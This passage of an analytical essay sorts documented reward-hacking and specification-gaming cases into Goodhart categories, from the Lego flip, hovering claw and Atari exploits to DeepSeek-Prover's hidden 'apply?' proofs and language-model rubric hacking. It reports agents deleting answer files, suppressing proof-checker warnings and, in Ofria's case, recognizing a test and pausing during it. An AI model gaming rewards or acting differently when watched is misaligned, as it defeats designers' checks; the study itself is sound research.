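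Causal Goodhart is the best label for the flipped brick. Normally, the bottom face is high because the arm lifted the brick, but the agent raised the face by flipping the brick over. Extremal Goodhart is also arguable, since an upside-down brick is an unusual state that the designers probably hadn't considered. But the proxy stayed within its ordinary range, because the bottom of a flipped brick is about as high as the bottom of an identical brick stacked on another.

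### The claw and the ball

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior, and the agent trained on preferences inferred from their choices. The people needed to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

An agent trained to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand learned instead to hover the hand between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be holding the ball. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to the human feedback, because the evaluators approved something that wasn't a grasp. A second camera probably would have helped, but more ratings from the same camera wouldn't have helped much.

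This is causal Goodhart with an intermediary, like the fever drug. A real grasp affects the picture, which affects the approval, but the agent changed the picture directly. The case would be adversarial only if the hand had some aim of its own, as the list's description suggests when it has the hand "pretend" to grasp in order to trick the evaluator. A simpler explanation is that training reinforced a position people happened to approve of. Rogero (2026) likewise writes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that these early systems found such behaviors more or less by accident.

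### The creatures that wouldn't jump

The evolved design comes from work by Krcah in 2008, which Lehman and colleagues retell. Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored each one by the highest point its center of gravity reached. Most were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some scored well by being tall towers that never moved.

To close this loophole, he changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times better than before. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked off, fell head-first and somersaulted, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

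Lehman and colleagues count this as a misspecified fitness function, and in the DeepMind grouping it would be a badly specified outcome. In Goodhart terms it is extremal, because a taller creature can get its foot higher by toppling over, so among very tall bodies the score no longer depended on jumping. The failure isn't causal, because the fitness function only selected among candidate bodies, as with the circuit that became a radio. The causal label still looks plausible because the foot went up without a jump.

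### What the collections can show

A collection shows that certain failures happen and that they vary widely. The variety matters because fixing one loophole can open another, as happened with Krcah's second score. But a collection can't show how often failures happen. Lehman and colleagues describe theirs as "greatest hits" and suggest surveying researchers to find out how common such surprises are. They write that a gap between the intended and the actual score is probably the most common surprise in their field, but this is an opinion based on experience.

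The Lego paper shows how selective the record is. Popov and colleagues mention three failures in a single sentence. Besides the flip, some agents grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible, and some avoided stacking because they would lose the grasping reward before they received the stacking reward. Avoiding stacking is a good example of gaming, but Krakovna's list includes only the flip, which is the most striking on video. Many other failures are never published. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually report the final, successful experiment as though it were the only one.

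The collections also reflect when people assembled them. Rogero treats the boat and the claw as early history, and most of his cases from 2026 are language models that cheat on tests. The 69-entry list, in which 50 entries come from evolution or reinforcement learning, has few similar cases.

Whether a case counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted. The Go program AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol surprised human experts and helped win the game, so people admired it. Krakovna and colleagues place that move on the same spectrum as a robot flipping a brick instead of stacking it, and say there is no objective way to tell inventive solutions from specification gaming.

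Krakovna's list counts one evolved circuit as specification gaming, while Lehman and colleagues put it among the legitimate solutions. Adrian Thompson evolved the circuit in the 1990s to distinguish a high tone from a low one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but it worked only at the temperature of his lab and relied on quirks of one particular chip. It got worse when he disabled parts that weren't connected to the main circuit. The circuit was a success if Thompson wanted it only for that chip in that room, but a failure if he wanted a design he could use elsewhere.

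### Attempts to label the examples

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests sorting the entries in Krakovna's list into the Goodhart categories as a simple project. Nobody seems to have published the result, or any figures on how often independent labelers agree.

The AI Incident Database records the boat race with standard labels for the type of risk, its cause, its timing and whether it was intentional, but none of these describes how the score diverged from the goal. The timing label is "post-deployment", which is odd for an agent that OpenAI trained for an internal benchmark.

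Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, do report agreement, but about training episodes. Three experts labeled 2,156 episodes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.847. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two experts would agree on half the episodes by chance, a kappa of 0.847 means they agreed on about 92%. This is high, but it is weak evidence of how well people would agree on a collection's entries. An expert looking at an episode can compare the proxy reward with a measured true objective, while an entry is often only a sentence or two. The study's six categories also overlap. Shihab and colleagues give changing the reward code as an example of reward tampering and changing the reward signal as an example of wireheading, and one act could easily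 do both.

### How the groups compare with the Goodhart categories

The table places one case in each of the five groups from the DeepMind article, and adds a second case for badly specified outcomes.

| Cause (2020) | Case | Goodhart category |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Boat circles for points | Extremal and causal |
| Badly specified outcome | Arm flips the Lego brick | Causal |
| Badly specified outcome | Evolved lens is over 20 meters thick | Extremal |
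| Human feedback | Claw hovers in front of the ball | Causal |
| Mistaken assumptions | Landing system overflows the force calculation | Extremal |
| Reward tampering | Program deletes the files with the right answers | Causal |

The lens described by Lehman and colleagues performed twice as well as two designs that an earlier paper had identified as probably the best possible. It met every formal requirement, but none of them limited its thickness. The case of the deleted files comes from a system that evolved repairs for faulty programs and scored each one by comparing its output with files of correct answers. Once one program had deleted those files, every program got a perfect score, including those that hadn't deleted anything. The case is causal, even though evolution only selects, because the deletion changed what the score meant for all the other candidates. The DeepMind article gives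 only hypothetical examples of tampering, but Krakovna's list includes this real one.

Badly specified outcomes and causal Goodhart only partly overlap. The flipped brick is an example of both, the thick lens only of badly specified outcomes, and the claw only of causal Goodhart. The 2020 grouping therefore doesn't match the Goodhart categories, at least in these examples. Tampering is the only group that fits mostly within one Goodhart category, as it did in the causal influence diagrams.

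The groups in Lehman and colleagues' collection don't match the four Goodhart categories either. The thick lens is both a misspecified fitness function and extremal. The aircraft landing system is also extremal, but it falls under unintended debugging. A third example is a misspecified fitness function but isn't extremal. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his self-copying digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The test's inputs never changed, and the organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop copying themselves during it. When he randomized the inputs, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test.

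Ofria's case is one of the few clear adversarial cases in either collection. Natural selection already favored fast copying before he introduced his test, much as the cobra breeders wanted money before the bounty. The organisms had no intentions, but a selection pressure separate from his measure was driving them, which wasn't true of the claw.

Regressional Goodhart is missing from the table because Krakovna's list includes clear hacks and excludes solutions that are merely suboptimal. When noise in a score leads to the selection of a design slightly worse than its score suggested, the case does not qualify, however often this happens.

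## Exploits of simulator and environment bugs

Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. If its reward was the distance it covered, that may be exactly what the designer meant to reward, and the trick would have earned nothing with correct physics. The fault was in the simulation, so it isn't obvious that any proxy failed.

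An exploit of a simulator or environment bug can be explained in four ways, each of which fits some documented cases and not others. Success in the simulator may have been a proxy for success in reality. The problem may be a mismatch between the design and the code, which is where Krakovna and Kumar expected causal failures. The bug may be an engineering fault unrelated to Goodhart's law. Or, if nobody wanted anything beyond the simulation, perhaps nothing failed.

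### Four documented exploits

Lehman and colleagues describe how Robert Feldt evolved software in 1997 to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. A good controller stops the aircraft without straining it, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected slow progress, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Some controllers created a force too large for the computer to store, and the simulator recorded it as zero. For example, if a program can store whole numbers only up to 65,535, a force of 65,000 gets a terrible score, but 65,536 rolls over to 0 and gets a perfect one.

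In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play Atari games with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a network, plays a game with each variant and combines the best ones. In Q*bert, one network finished the first level and then kept jumping between platforms, apparently at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly 1 million, but the game never moved on to the second level. The previous record was around 24,000.

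In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned 1 point at each step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' reward was the opposite. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and to lock away the ramps that seekers used to climb in. After 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. Surfing worked because an agent could move itself without touching the ground, and a box it was holding moved with it. Packt Hub lists other exploits from the project, such as seekers running at a ramp by a wall to launch themselves into the air.

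Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and scores points for destroying enemies. In one experiment, the true objective was the game score, but they deliberately rewarded agents for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks typically did well on both measures because they flew skillfully and earned points for passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on, so the plane survived and fired little without advancing.

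### Success in the simulator as a proxy for reality

Feldt's case fits extremal Goodhart with a change of regime well. He wanted controllers that would work on real aircraft, so the simulated score was the proxy. The simulated force followed the real one up to the largest number the computer could store, but beyond that point the relationship changed.

Other simulator errors have no such boundary. Lehman and colleagues also describe swimming creatures evolved by Karl Sims that reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts. His simulator used Euler's method, which calculates motion in short steps and treats the speed as constant within each step. For a part swinging on a spring, every step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², where ω measures how fast the part swings and Δt is the length of a step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a part that swings about once every six seconds (ω =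 1) gains 1% in energy per second. A part that swings ten times as fast has 2.7 times its initial energy after one second. The same formula holds at every swinging speed, but the error is too small to notice in slow movements. This is therefore extremal Goodhart by model insufficiency, like the gardener's straight line for fertilizer and tomatoes.

The hide-and-seek case is less clear, because nobody wanted real robots to play the game. Baker and colleagues wanted to show that competition can produce "human-relevant" skills, such as tool use, in a physically realistic world. No human could surf a box this way, but it is still tool use. They seem unsure how to classify it, since they count box surfing among the six strategies that show growing complexity and later list it among unwanted behaviors. If box surfing was a failure, it would be extremal, because simulated physics was a fair guide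 to real physics until an agent pushed itself along in mid-air.

The stalled plane example doesn't fit at all. The true objective was the score in the same simulated game, so the difference between simulation and reality doesn't matter.

### Bugs between the design and the code

All these bugs lie in the gap between design and implementation if the environment's code counts as part of the implementation, as it does for Krakovna and Kumar. They called failures in this gap causal because a bug may let an agent change its reward without affecting the true objective. But a bug in this gap doesn't always produce a causal failure. Box surfing, for example, doesn't let the seekers change their reward that way. They do reach the shelter and see the hiders, and the reward correctly records this.

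The stalled plane is a case of causal Goodhart, even though the agent didn't overwrite anything. Normally a plane that stays alive also flies past checkpoints, which earns points, but the bug let the agent stay alive without flying on. The failure required both a bug in the game's code and a flaw in the reward. If Pan and colleagues had rewarded the game score, stopping the plane would have been a poor strategy, and without the bug their reward mostly led to good flying. Their summary of the experiments lists this reward as causing no misalignment, which fairly describes the trend across network sizes but leaves out the stalled planes.

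### Bugs as engineering faults

Lehman and colleagues treat exploited bugs separately from misspecified fitness functions and mention Goodhart's law only in connection with the latter. This gives some support to the view that Goodhart's law has nothing to do with bugs, but the two categories are hard to separate. For example, William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' energy model as the fitness function. The search put every atom at the same point in space, which the model didn't rule out. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a misspecified fitness function, though the cause was a flaw in a physics calculation, as in Feldt's case.

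In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) instead count bugs in training environments as "subtle misspecifications" of the reward. Krakovna and colleagues likewise include the choice of environment in the task specification. They call the problem a failure of abstraction, meaning the designer assumed something false about the world, often without noticing. A designer of a real traffic system could make the same mistake by assuming that the routing software has no security holes.

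Whether an exploit counts as a fault in the environment or in the reward depends partly on which one the designers choose to fix. Baker and colleagues stopped hiders from running away by taking 10 points from agents that strayed too far outside an 18-meter square. A wall might have kept the hiders in without changing the reward.

A more useful test is whether optimization did the damage, which Manheim and Garrabrant require of any Goodhart failure. In another case from Lehman and colleagues, Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved controllers for a simulated robot arm whose main motor had stopped working because of a bug. Evolution took five times as long as before, but it produced controllers that reached the target by whipping the arm's elbow around. This bug did harm from the start, and a high score still meant that the arm had reached the target, so it was only an engineering fault. Feldt's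 overflow would have been harmless with sensible controllers. It mattered because the search favored controllers that triggered it, so it was also a Goodhart failure.

### When the game is the goal

Krakovna and colleagues say that if researchers use Atari games only to test whether an algorithm can get a high score, it doesn't matter whether the algorithm uses a loophole. In that case, the proxy and the true objective are the same, and the million points in Q*bert are legitimate.

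Even experts can't always tell whether an agent is exploiting a bug or playing well. Another Q*bert network repeatedly jumped off the platforms to lure an enemy to its death. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the network lost a life by jumping but earned a new one from the points for the enemy, which sounds like clever play within the rules. Lehman and many coauthors, including Chrabaszcz and Hutter, attribute the same trick to a known bug that kept the game from counting the lost life.

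A benchmark score is also a proxy for how good the algorithm is, and here the bug does cause trouble. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained each algorithm three times and tested each resulting network on 30 games. These are the average Q*bert scores after the longer training time:

| Training run | Their evolution strategy | OpenAI's evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 5,075 |
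| Worst | 5,137 | 4,300 |

The best network got a low score in 22 of its 30 games, so its average describes neither the games where it triggered the bug nor the games where it didn't. Choosing an algorithm by that average would mostly reward a lucky discovery, which is regressional Goodhart. Chrabaszcz and colleagues avoided this by comparing scores by rank, so a million points counted no more than any other top score. Across eight games, their algorithm did significantly better in 9 of 24 comparisons and worse in 7, a much more modest result than the Q*bert average suggests.

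### A proof checker that missed unfinished proofs

A language-model case from 2025 involves Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Someone writing a proof can fill a gap with "sorry", and Lean warns that the proof is incomplete. The command "apply?" searches Lean's library for a theorem that would finish the current step, and if it finds none, it fills the gap with a hidden "sorry".

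In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write Lean proofs, with a reward of 1 if Lean verified the proof and 0 otherwise. It is hard to think of a better reward for this task. They reported that the model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. Within a day, users of the Lean Zulip forum noticed in the thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025) that both PutnamBench proofs in the paper's appendix relied on "apply?" and proved almost nothing. They found the same flaw in one proof from another benchmark, miniF2F. InfoQ (2025) reported similar doubts from Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician at Epoch AI.

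In a later thread, members of the Lean Zulip forum narrowed down the cause. When a certain error occurred, "apply?" suppressed all warnings and errors, so the proof looked fine even though Lean hadn't added the theorem to its records. DeepSeek could have caught this by checking afterwards that the theorem was there. Jason Rute at first called the problem a bug in Lean, while Patrick Massot mostly blamed DeepSeek for not checking that Lean's kernel, the core program that makes the final check on proofs, had accepted the proof.

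It's unclear whether training taught the model this trick. Rute was surprised that "apply?" didn't appear more often, since "you could solve everything with it", and only one of the published miniF2F solutions used it. But he later wrote on Lean Zulip that a smaller version of the model often used "apply?" with a step that triggers the error. If training reinforced the trick, the failure is causal, because the model suppressed the warning without finishing the proof. A benchmark may also count a problem as solved if just one of many attempts passes. If the model produced the trick by chance and the benchmark only selected the attempts that passed, the failure is extremal.

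The effect on the headline result was probably small. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a paper on a rival system, credits DeepSeek's model with solving 47 PutnamBench problems, with 1,024 attempts at each. Removing the two appendix proofs from the headline result would give the same number, though the match may be a coincidence.

In July 2026, Lean fixed a bug in its proof-checking kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). A malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug to make it accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. The bug didn't affect the separate tool that Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

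### Why the location of the bug matters

A bug can affect how the simulated world behaves (its dynamics), how the code calculates reward from events, or how a separate program judges the result.

| Location of the bug | Case | Is the score accurate? | Goodhart category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Seekers surf on boxes | Yes | Extremal if the skills should be realistic, otherwise none |
| Dynamics | Q*bert platforms blink | Yes | None if the score is the goal |
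| Dynamics | Riverraid plane stalls | Yes | Causal |
| Reward calculation | Landing force overflows | No | Extremal |
| Reward calculation | Carbon atoms share one point | No | Extremal |
| Scoring software | "apply?" hides a gap in a proof | No | Causal or extremal |

When the bug is in the dynamics, the score is an accurate record of what happened in the simulation. A proxy has failed only if the designer wanted something that the score didn't measure, such as realistic skills or progress along the river. When the bug is in the reward calculation or the scoring software, the score is wrong about the very thing it was supposed to measure, so there is a failed proxy even if nobody cares about the world outside. (Feldt's overflow is a borderline case, since the force was part of the physics, but it earned a perfect score because it was also the measure of strain.)

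The location of the flaw also affects which checks will work. Recalculating the score with independent software would expose a hidden gap in a proof, but it would miss box surfing, because the seekers did find the hiders. To catch box surfing, you have to watch the agents or test them under different physics.

Exploits of environment bugs only partly overlap with extremal Goodhart. Feldt's overflow belongs to both categories. The stalled plane also exploited a bug, but it is a case of causal Goodhart. The evolved lens that was over 20 meters thick is a case of extremal Goodhart that involved no bug.

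## Proxy rewards with wrong weights, wrong concepts or wrong scope

Most of the failures that Pan and colleagues studied in 2022 involved no bug like the one that stalled the Riverraid plane. They wrote faulty rewards on purpose and sorted them by how each one differed from the true objective, using traffic control to illustrate the three types:

- *Misweighting.* The proxy includes the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. A city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, which lowers carbon emissions, but its reward penalizes acceleration too little.
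- *Ontological misspecification.* The proxy captures the goal with a different concept. The city wants shorter commutes, but its reward measures the average speed of the cars.
- *Scope misspecification.* The proxy covers too small an area or too short a time. The city measures speed only on highways, and the congestion moves to local streets.

### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues used four environments. The agent drove a few of the cars in a traffic simulator, flew the plane in Riverraid, gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and set social distancing rules in a simulation of COVID-19 based on data from Austin, Texas.

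| Environment | Type | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Uses speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Misweighting | Penalizes health costs too little | No | No |
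| COVID-19 | Ontological | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Ontological | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell for one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four with ontological errors and the only one with a scope error. There are too few proxies to rank the types by how often they fail. If four of the eight misweighted and ontological proxies had failed at random, at least three of the failures would have been ontological 24% of the time.

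The experiments measured how the results changed as the agents became better at optimizing. Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. They also tried three other measures:

- *Action resolution.* They rounded the car's acceleration to multiples of a fixed step. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.
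- *Observation quality.* More random testing for COVID-19 gave the agent better information about infections. The true reward fell slightly.
- *Training time.* In Riverraid, training longer on the misweighted reward raised the true reward at first and then lowered it.

The last result seems to contradict the table, which lists the Riverraid misweighting as harmless. The most likely explanation is that the table shows the effect of increasing network size, while the other experiment varied training time. Pan and colleagues also describe the true objective differently in the two places, once as scoring points while moving smoothly and once as staying alive while moving smoothly, so the experiments may not have used exactly the same reward.

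A second set of figures also makes misweighting look less harmless. One of the researchers labeled policies as acceptable or problematic for a benchmark on detecting bad policies. In the two traffic tasks with misweighted rewards, 7 of 10 and 9 of 12 policies were labeled problematic, although the table lists one of these misweightings as harmless. The labels are relative to other policies and exclude ambiguous ones, so they don't show how often misweighting causes trouble, but "one in four" is probably too low.

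### The car that refused to merge

In the best-known of these experiments, cars on an on-ramp merge onto a busy highway. The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which let the many cars on the highway drive faster but left the people in the stopped car stuck.

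Suppose ten cars each have 10 km to go. If the tenth car merges, they all drive at 50 km/h and arrive in 12 minutes. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine drive at 60 km/h and arrive in 10 minutes, and the average speed of all ten rises to 54 km/h. The nine drivers save 18 minutes in total, so the average commute gets longer once the tenth car's trip takes more than 30 minutes. An agent rewarded for average speed still has no reason to let that car merge.

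This is extremal Goodhart by model insufficiency. Average speed is a good guide to average commute time when all the cars travel at similar speeds, but a very poor guide when one car isn't moving. It isn't causal Goodhart, because the failure doesn't require an intervention. Someone who searched traffic records for the moment with the highest average speed could also pick one with a car stuck on a ramp.

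*Correlated Proxies* supports this explanation. Under a standard model of human driving, higher average speeds went with shorter commutes, but people hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. When the researchers trained an agent on average speed alone, the penalty for commute time was about 25 times as large as with the simulated human drivers. When they also penalized the agent for entering situations that were rare under human driving, it did better than the human model. But this remedy also helped in a version of the tomato garden, which is a causal case, so its success doesn't prove that the driving failure was extremal.

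Sudden failures like this one are hard to predict. Pan and colleagues tried to detect them by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small network they trusted. On the merging task, their three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%, where guessing would score 50%.

Not every ontological error is extremal. The stalled Riverraid plane had a reward based on the wrong concept too, and that failure was causal.

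The insulin case depends on whose objective counts as the true one. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, with an emergency visit costing $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32. At those prices, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units, and the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. *Correlated Proxies* instead treats health as the true objective and uses a proxy that gives too much weight to saving money. Both choices are reasonable, and behavior that counts as a failure under one could be correct under the other.

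### When only the weights are wrong

Suppose a city must choose between two traffic plans. It cares equally about commute time and acceleration, but its proxy gives acceleration a weight of only 0.1. Lower scores are better.

| Plan | Commute | Acceleration | True cost | Proxy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 10.2 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 17 | 9.8 |

The city chooses plan B, which is much worse. Its measurements were exact, so there was no noise. It only chose between finished plans, so it can't have broken a causal link, and no second agent was involved. These facts rule out regressional, causal and adversarial Goodhart, at least in their ordinary senses.

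A wrong weight does harm only if it changes which option comes out best. Here that happens only if the weight is below 1/6. With a weight of 0.2, plan A costs 10.4 and plan B costs 10.6, so the city still makes the right choice despite the wrong weight. This may be why some of Pan and colleagues' misweightings seemed harmless.

Whether "extremal by model insufficiency" fits depends on the other plans the city has seen. The proxy cost equals the true cost minus 0.9 times the acceleration. If ordinary plans have accelerations between 2 and 3 and commutes between 10 and 14, this error varies little, and the two costs can rank two plans differently only if their commutes differ by less than 1. Plan B, with an acceleration of 8, lies far outside that range. The failure is then extremal, because the proxy was a good guide until the search reached an unusual plan.

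But if ordinary plans already had accelerations anywhere from 2 to 8, the city's proxy was a poor measure from the start. Calling this failure extremal would only be a way to give every failure a category, because Manheim and Garrabrant require optimization to cause the collapse, and here nothing collapsed.

Third, acceleration may vary across hundreds of plans much as random error would. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss this as an "ignored additional cause", meaning that the goal depends on something the metric leaves out. If the neglected factor is distributed like the error the regulator expected, the result is a worse regressional failure. If it has a different distribution, the result is model insufficiency, and if its effect is nonlinear, the result is a change of regime. The same wrong weight can therefore lead to different Goodhart failures, or to none.

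### The angle between two rewards

Karwowski and colleagues treat each reward function as a direction and measure how far apart two rewards are by the angle between them. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies the same way. The angle between the city's two cost formulas is about 39°.

The cleaning robot whose proxy swaps the values of the kitchen and the attic is also a case of misweighting. If you plot its policies by minutes spent in each room, the true reward points along (2, 1) and the proxy along (1, 2), about 37° apart.

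The robot's true reward fell only once the hour was full, which loosely fits extremal Goodhart. But it doesn't match either of Manheim and Garrabrant's two forms well. In those, an approximation gets worse or a new relation takes over, whereas the robot ran out of moves that improved both the proxy and the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to decide when to stop training. If the designer knows that the angle is at most θ, she should stop as soon as

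gain in proxy / distance moved < sin θ × ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's direction. For the robot, sin θ is 0.6 and ‖R‖ is 2.24, so the threshold is 1.34. While the hour is filling up, each unit of distance adds 2.24 to the proxy. Once it is full, each unit adds only 0.71. The rule therefore stops training at 40 minutes in the attic and 20 in the kitchen, the best point on the robot's path.

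The rule is cautious because it stops if any true reward within the angle could get worse. If the designer cared only about the attic, her objective would be about 27° from the proxy, so the same rule would apply and leave her with 40 minutes of useful cleaning instead of 60. In the experiments, the rule prevented every Goodhart drop but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also requires a reliable limit on the angle, which a designer who doesn't know her weights are wrong is unlikely to have.

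A small angle makes a drop less likely but doesn't rule out a severe one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes proxies that give some reward for a stage on the way to the goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but is followed by 1,000 steps of waiting, and the proxy wrongly gives 5 points, a twentieth of the goal's reward, for each step spent at an earlier stage. Going to the goal averages about 0.1 points a step, so the agent stays at the earlier stage and never reaches the goal.

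The geometry doesn't distinguish between Pan and colleagues' three types, because a wrong weight, a wrong concept and a wrong scope can all turn the proxy by the same angle. Designers can use the types to work out what to correct in the formula, but the geometry is more useful for predicting whether the error will matter.

### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied proxies that omit some of the attributes of the world that the designer values. In their model, resources are limited, so the agent must trade some attributes against others.

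Their example is a recommender system whose designer values ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The table below uses an invented starting point, with high diversity and well-being:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
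|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, trading diversity for revenue is worthwhile because the system has plenty of diversity and little revenue. After the halfway point, the loss in diversity outweighs the gain in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

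They also prove a stronger result. Suppose that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Then optimizing a fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any level you name, whatever algorithm the agent uses. If the second condition fails, the loss can be small. In the recommender example, the designer ends up only about 2 points worse off than at the start, because pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

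This failure is usually extremal, since optimizing the proxy improves outcomes at first and harms them later. It also shows that the first two types of misspecification are hard to separate, because omitting an attribute is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Pan and colleagues call the COVID-19 reward that ignores political cost ontological. They would presumably have called it misweighted if it had given political cost a weight of 0.001, even though the agent would probably have behaved the same way.

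One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is to keep changing the proxy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources this uses. At the start of the recommender example, revenue is seven times as sensitive as diversity, so it belongs in the proxy. Halfway through, all four attributes are equally sensitive, and the designer should stop the agent. This works if the agent moves slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. If the agent might waste them without limit, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

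In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that most recorded reward hacking has been benign, and ask when it would be catastrophic. They consider fixed proxies that reward only outcomes, in worlds where pursuing an unrelated goal very competently is much worse than acting at random. In such worlds, a capable enough agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what she wants. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount can prevent the catastrophe and still produce valuable results.

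### Weights and omissions in language-model training

Developers now often train language models on the sum of several rewards, so the weights are a common problem. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, rewarded models for correct answers and for short ones. When they asked a small Qwen model for the remainder of 46⁹²⁵ divided by 21, the version trained only on correctness found the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens (pieces of text). The version trained on the sum of both rewards gave the wrong answer, 1, in 8 tokens.

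Lowering the weight on brevity only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for a model of one size failed for another. To see how this can happen in a simplified case, suppose a bare guess always earns the brevity reward but is always wrong, while a full solution is never short enough to earn it. If the model solves 60% of the problems it works through, a brevity weight of 0.3 is safe, because guessing earns 0.3 and working earns 0.6 on average. If it solves only 20%, working earns an average of 0.2, which is less than guessing earns.

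Li and colleagues' remedy is to reward brevity only when the answer is correct. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 58% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22% when trained on the sum of the two rewards. Its answers were also 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

This failure doesn't fit neatly into Pan and colleagues' three types. The designer wanted both correctness and brevity, and the rewards measured them over the right domain. The mistake was to add the two rewards, because brevity has no value in a wrong answer. A small enough weight on brevity might hide the mistake on one set of problems, but any positive weight still gives a short wrong answer some credit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, also concludes from experience that retuning the weights changes the exact hack without removing the opportunity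 for one. In one of its runs, the reward was 0.50 while accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Rubrics are a better test of the difference between wrong weights and omissions. A rubric is a list of criteria, and another language model checks which of them an answer meets. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) grouped the criteria for chat answers into five dimensions. As the total score rose, answers got steadily worse on criteria about conciseness, which carried little weight.

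They then gave each dimension equal weight. Late in training, the average score on a chat benchmark was 72.5, compared with 67.4 for the original rubric. In medicine, where the original weights were already more balanced, the gain was only 1.9 points, about the same as from randomly dropping criteria. You would expect this pattern if misweighting caused part of the problem, although the experiments used only one model.

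Weighting a rubric's criteria equally can't make up for a criterion the rubric omits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested for such omissions using three strong models as judges. When the judges followed a medical rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Mistakes in applying the rubric during training are unlikely to explain this reversal, because a strong model was already doing the grading.

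Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, suggests leaving the weights out of training when people disagree about them or may change them later. A hospital could train a system to predict illness accurately and decide afterwards how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. This works less well when the people using the predictions find them hard to weigh.

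### Measuring too little of the world

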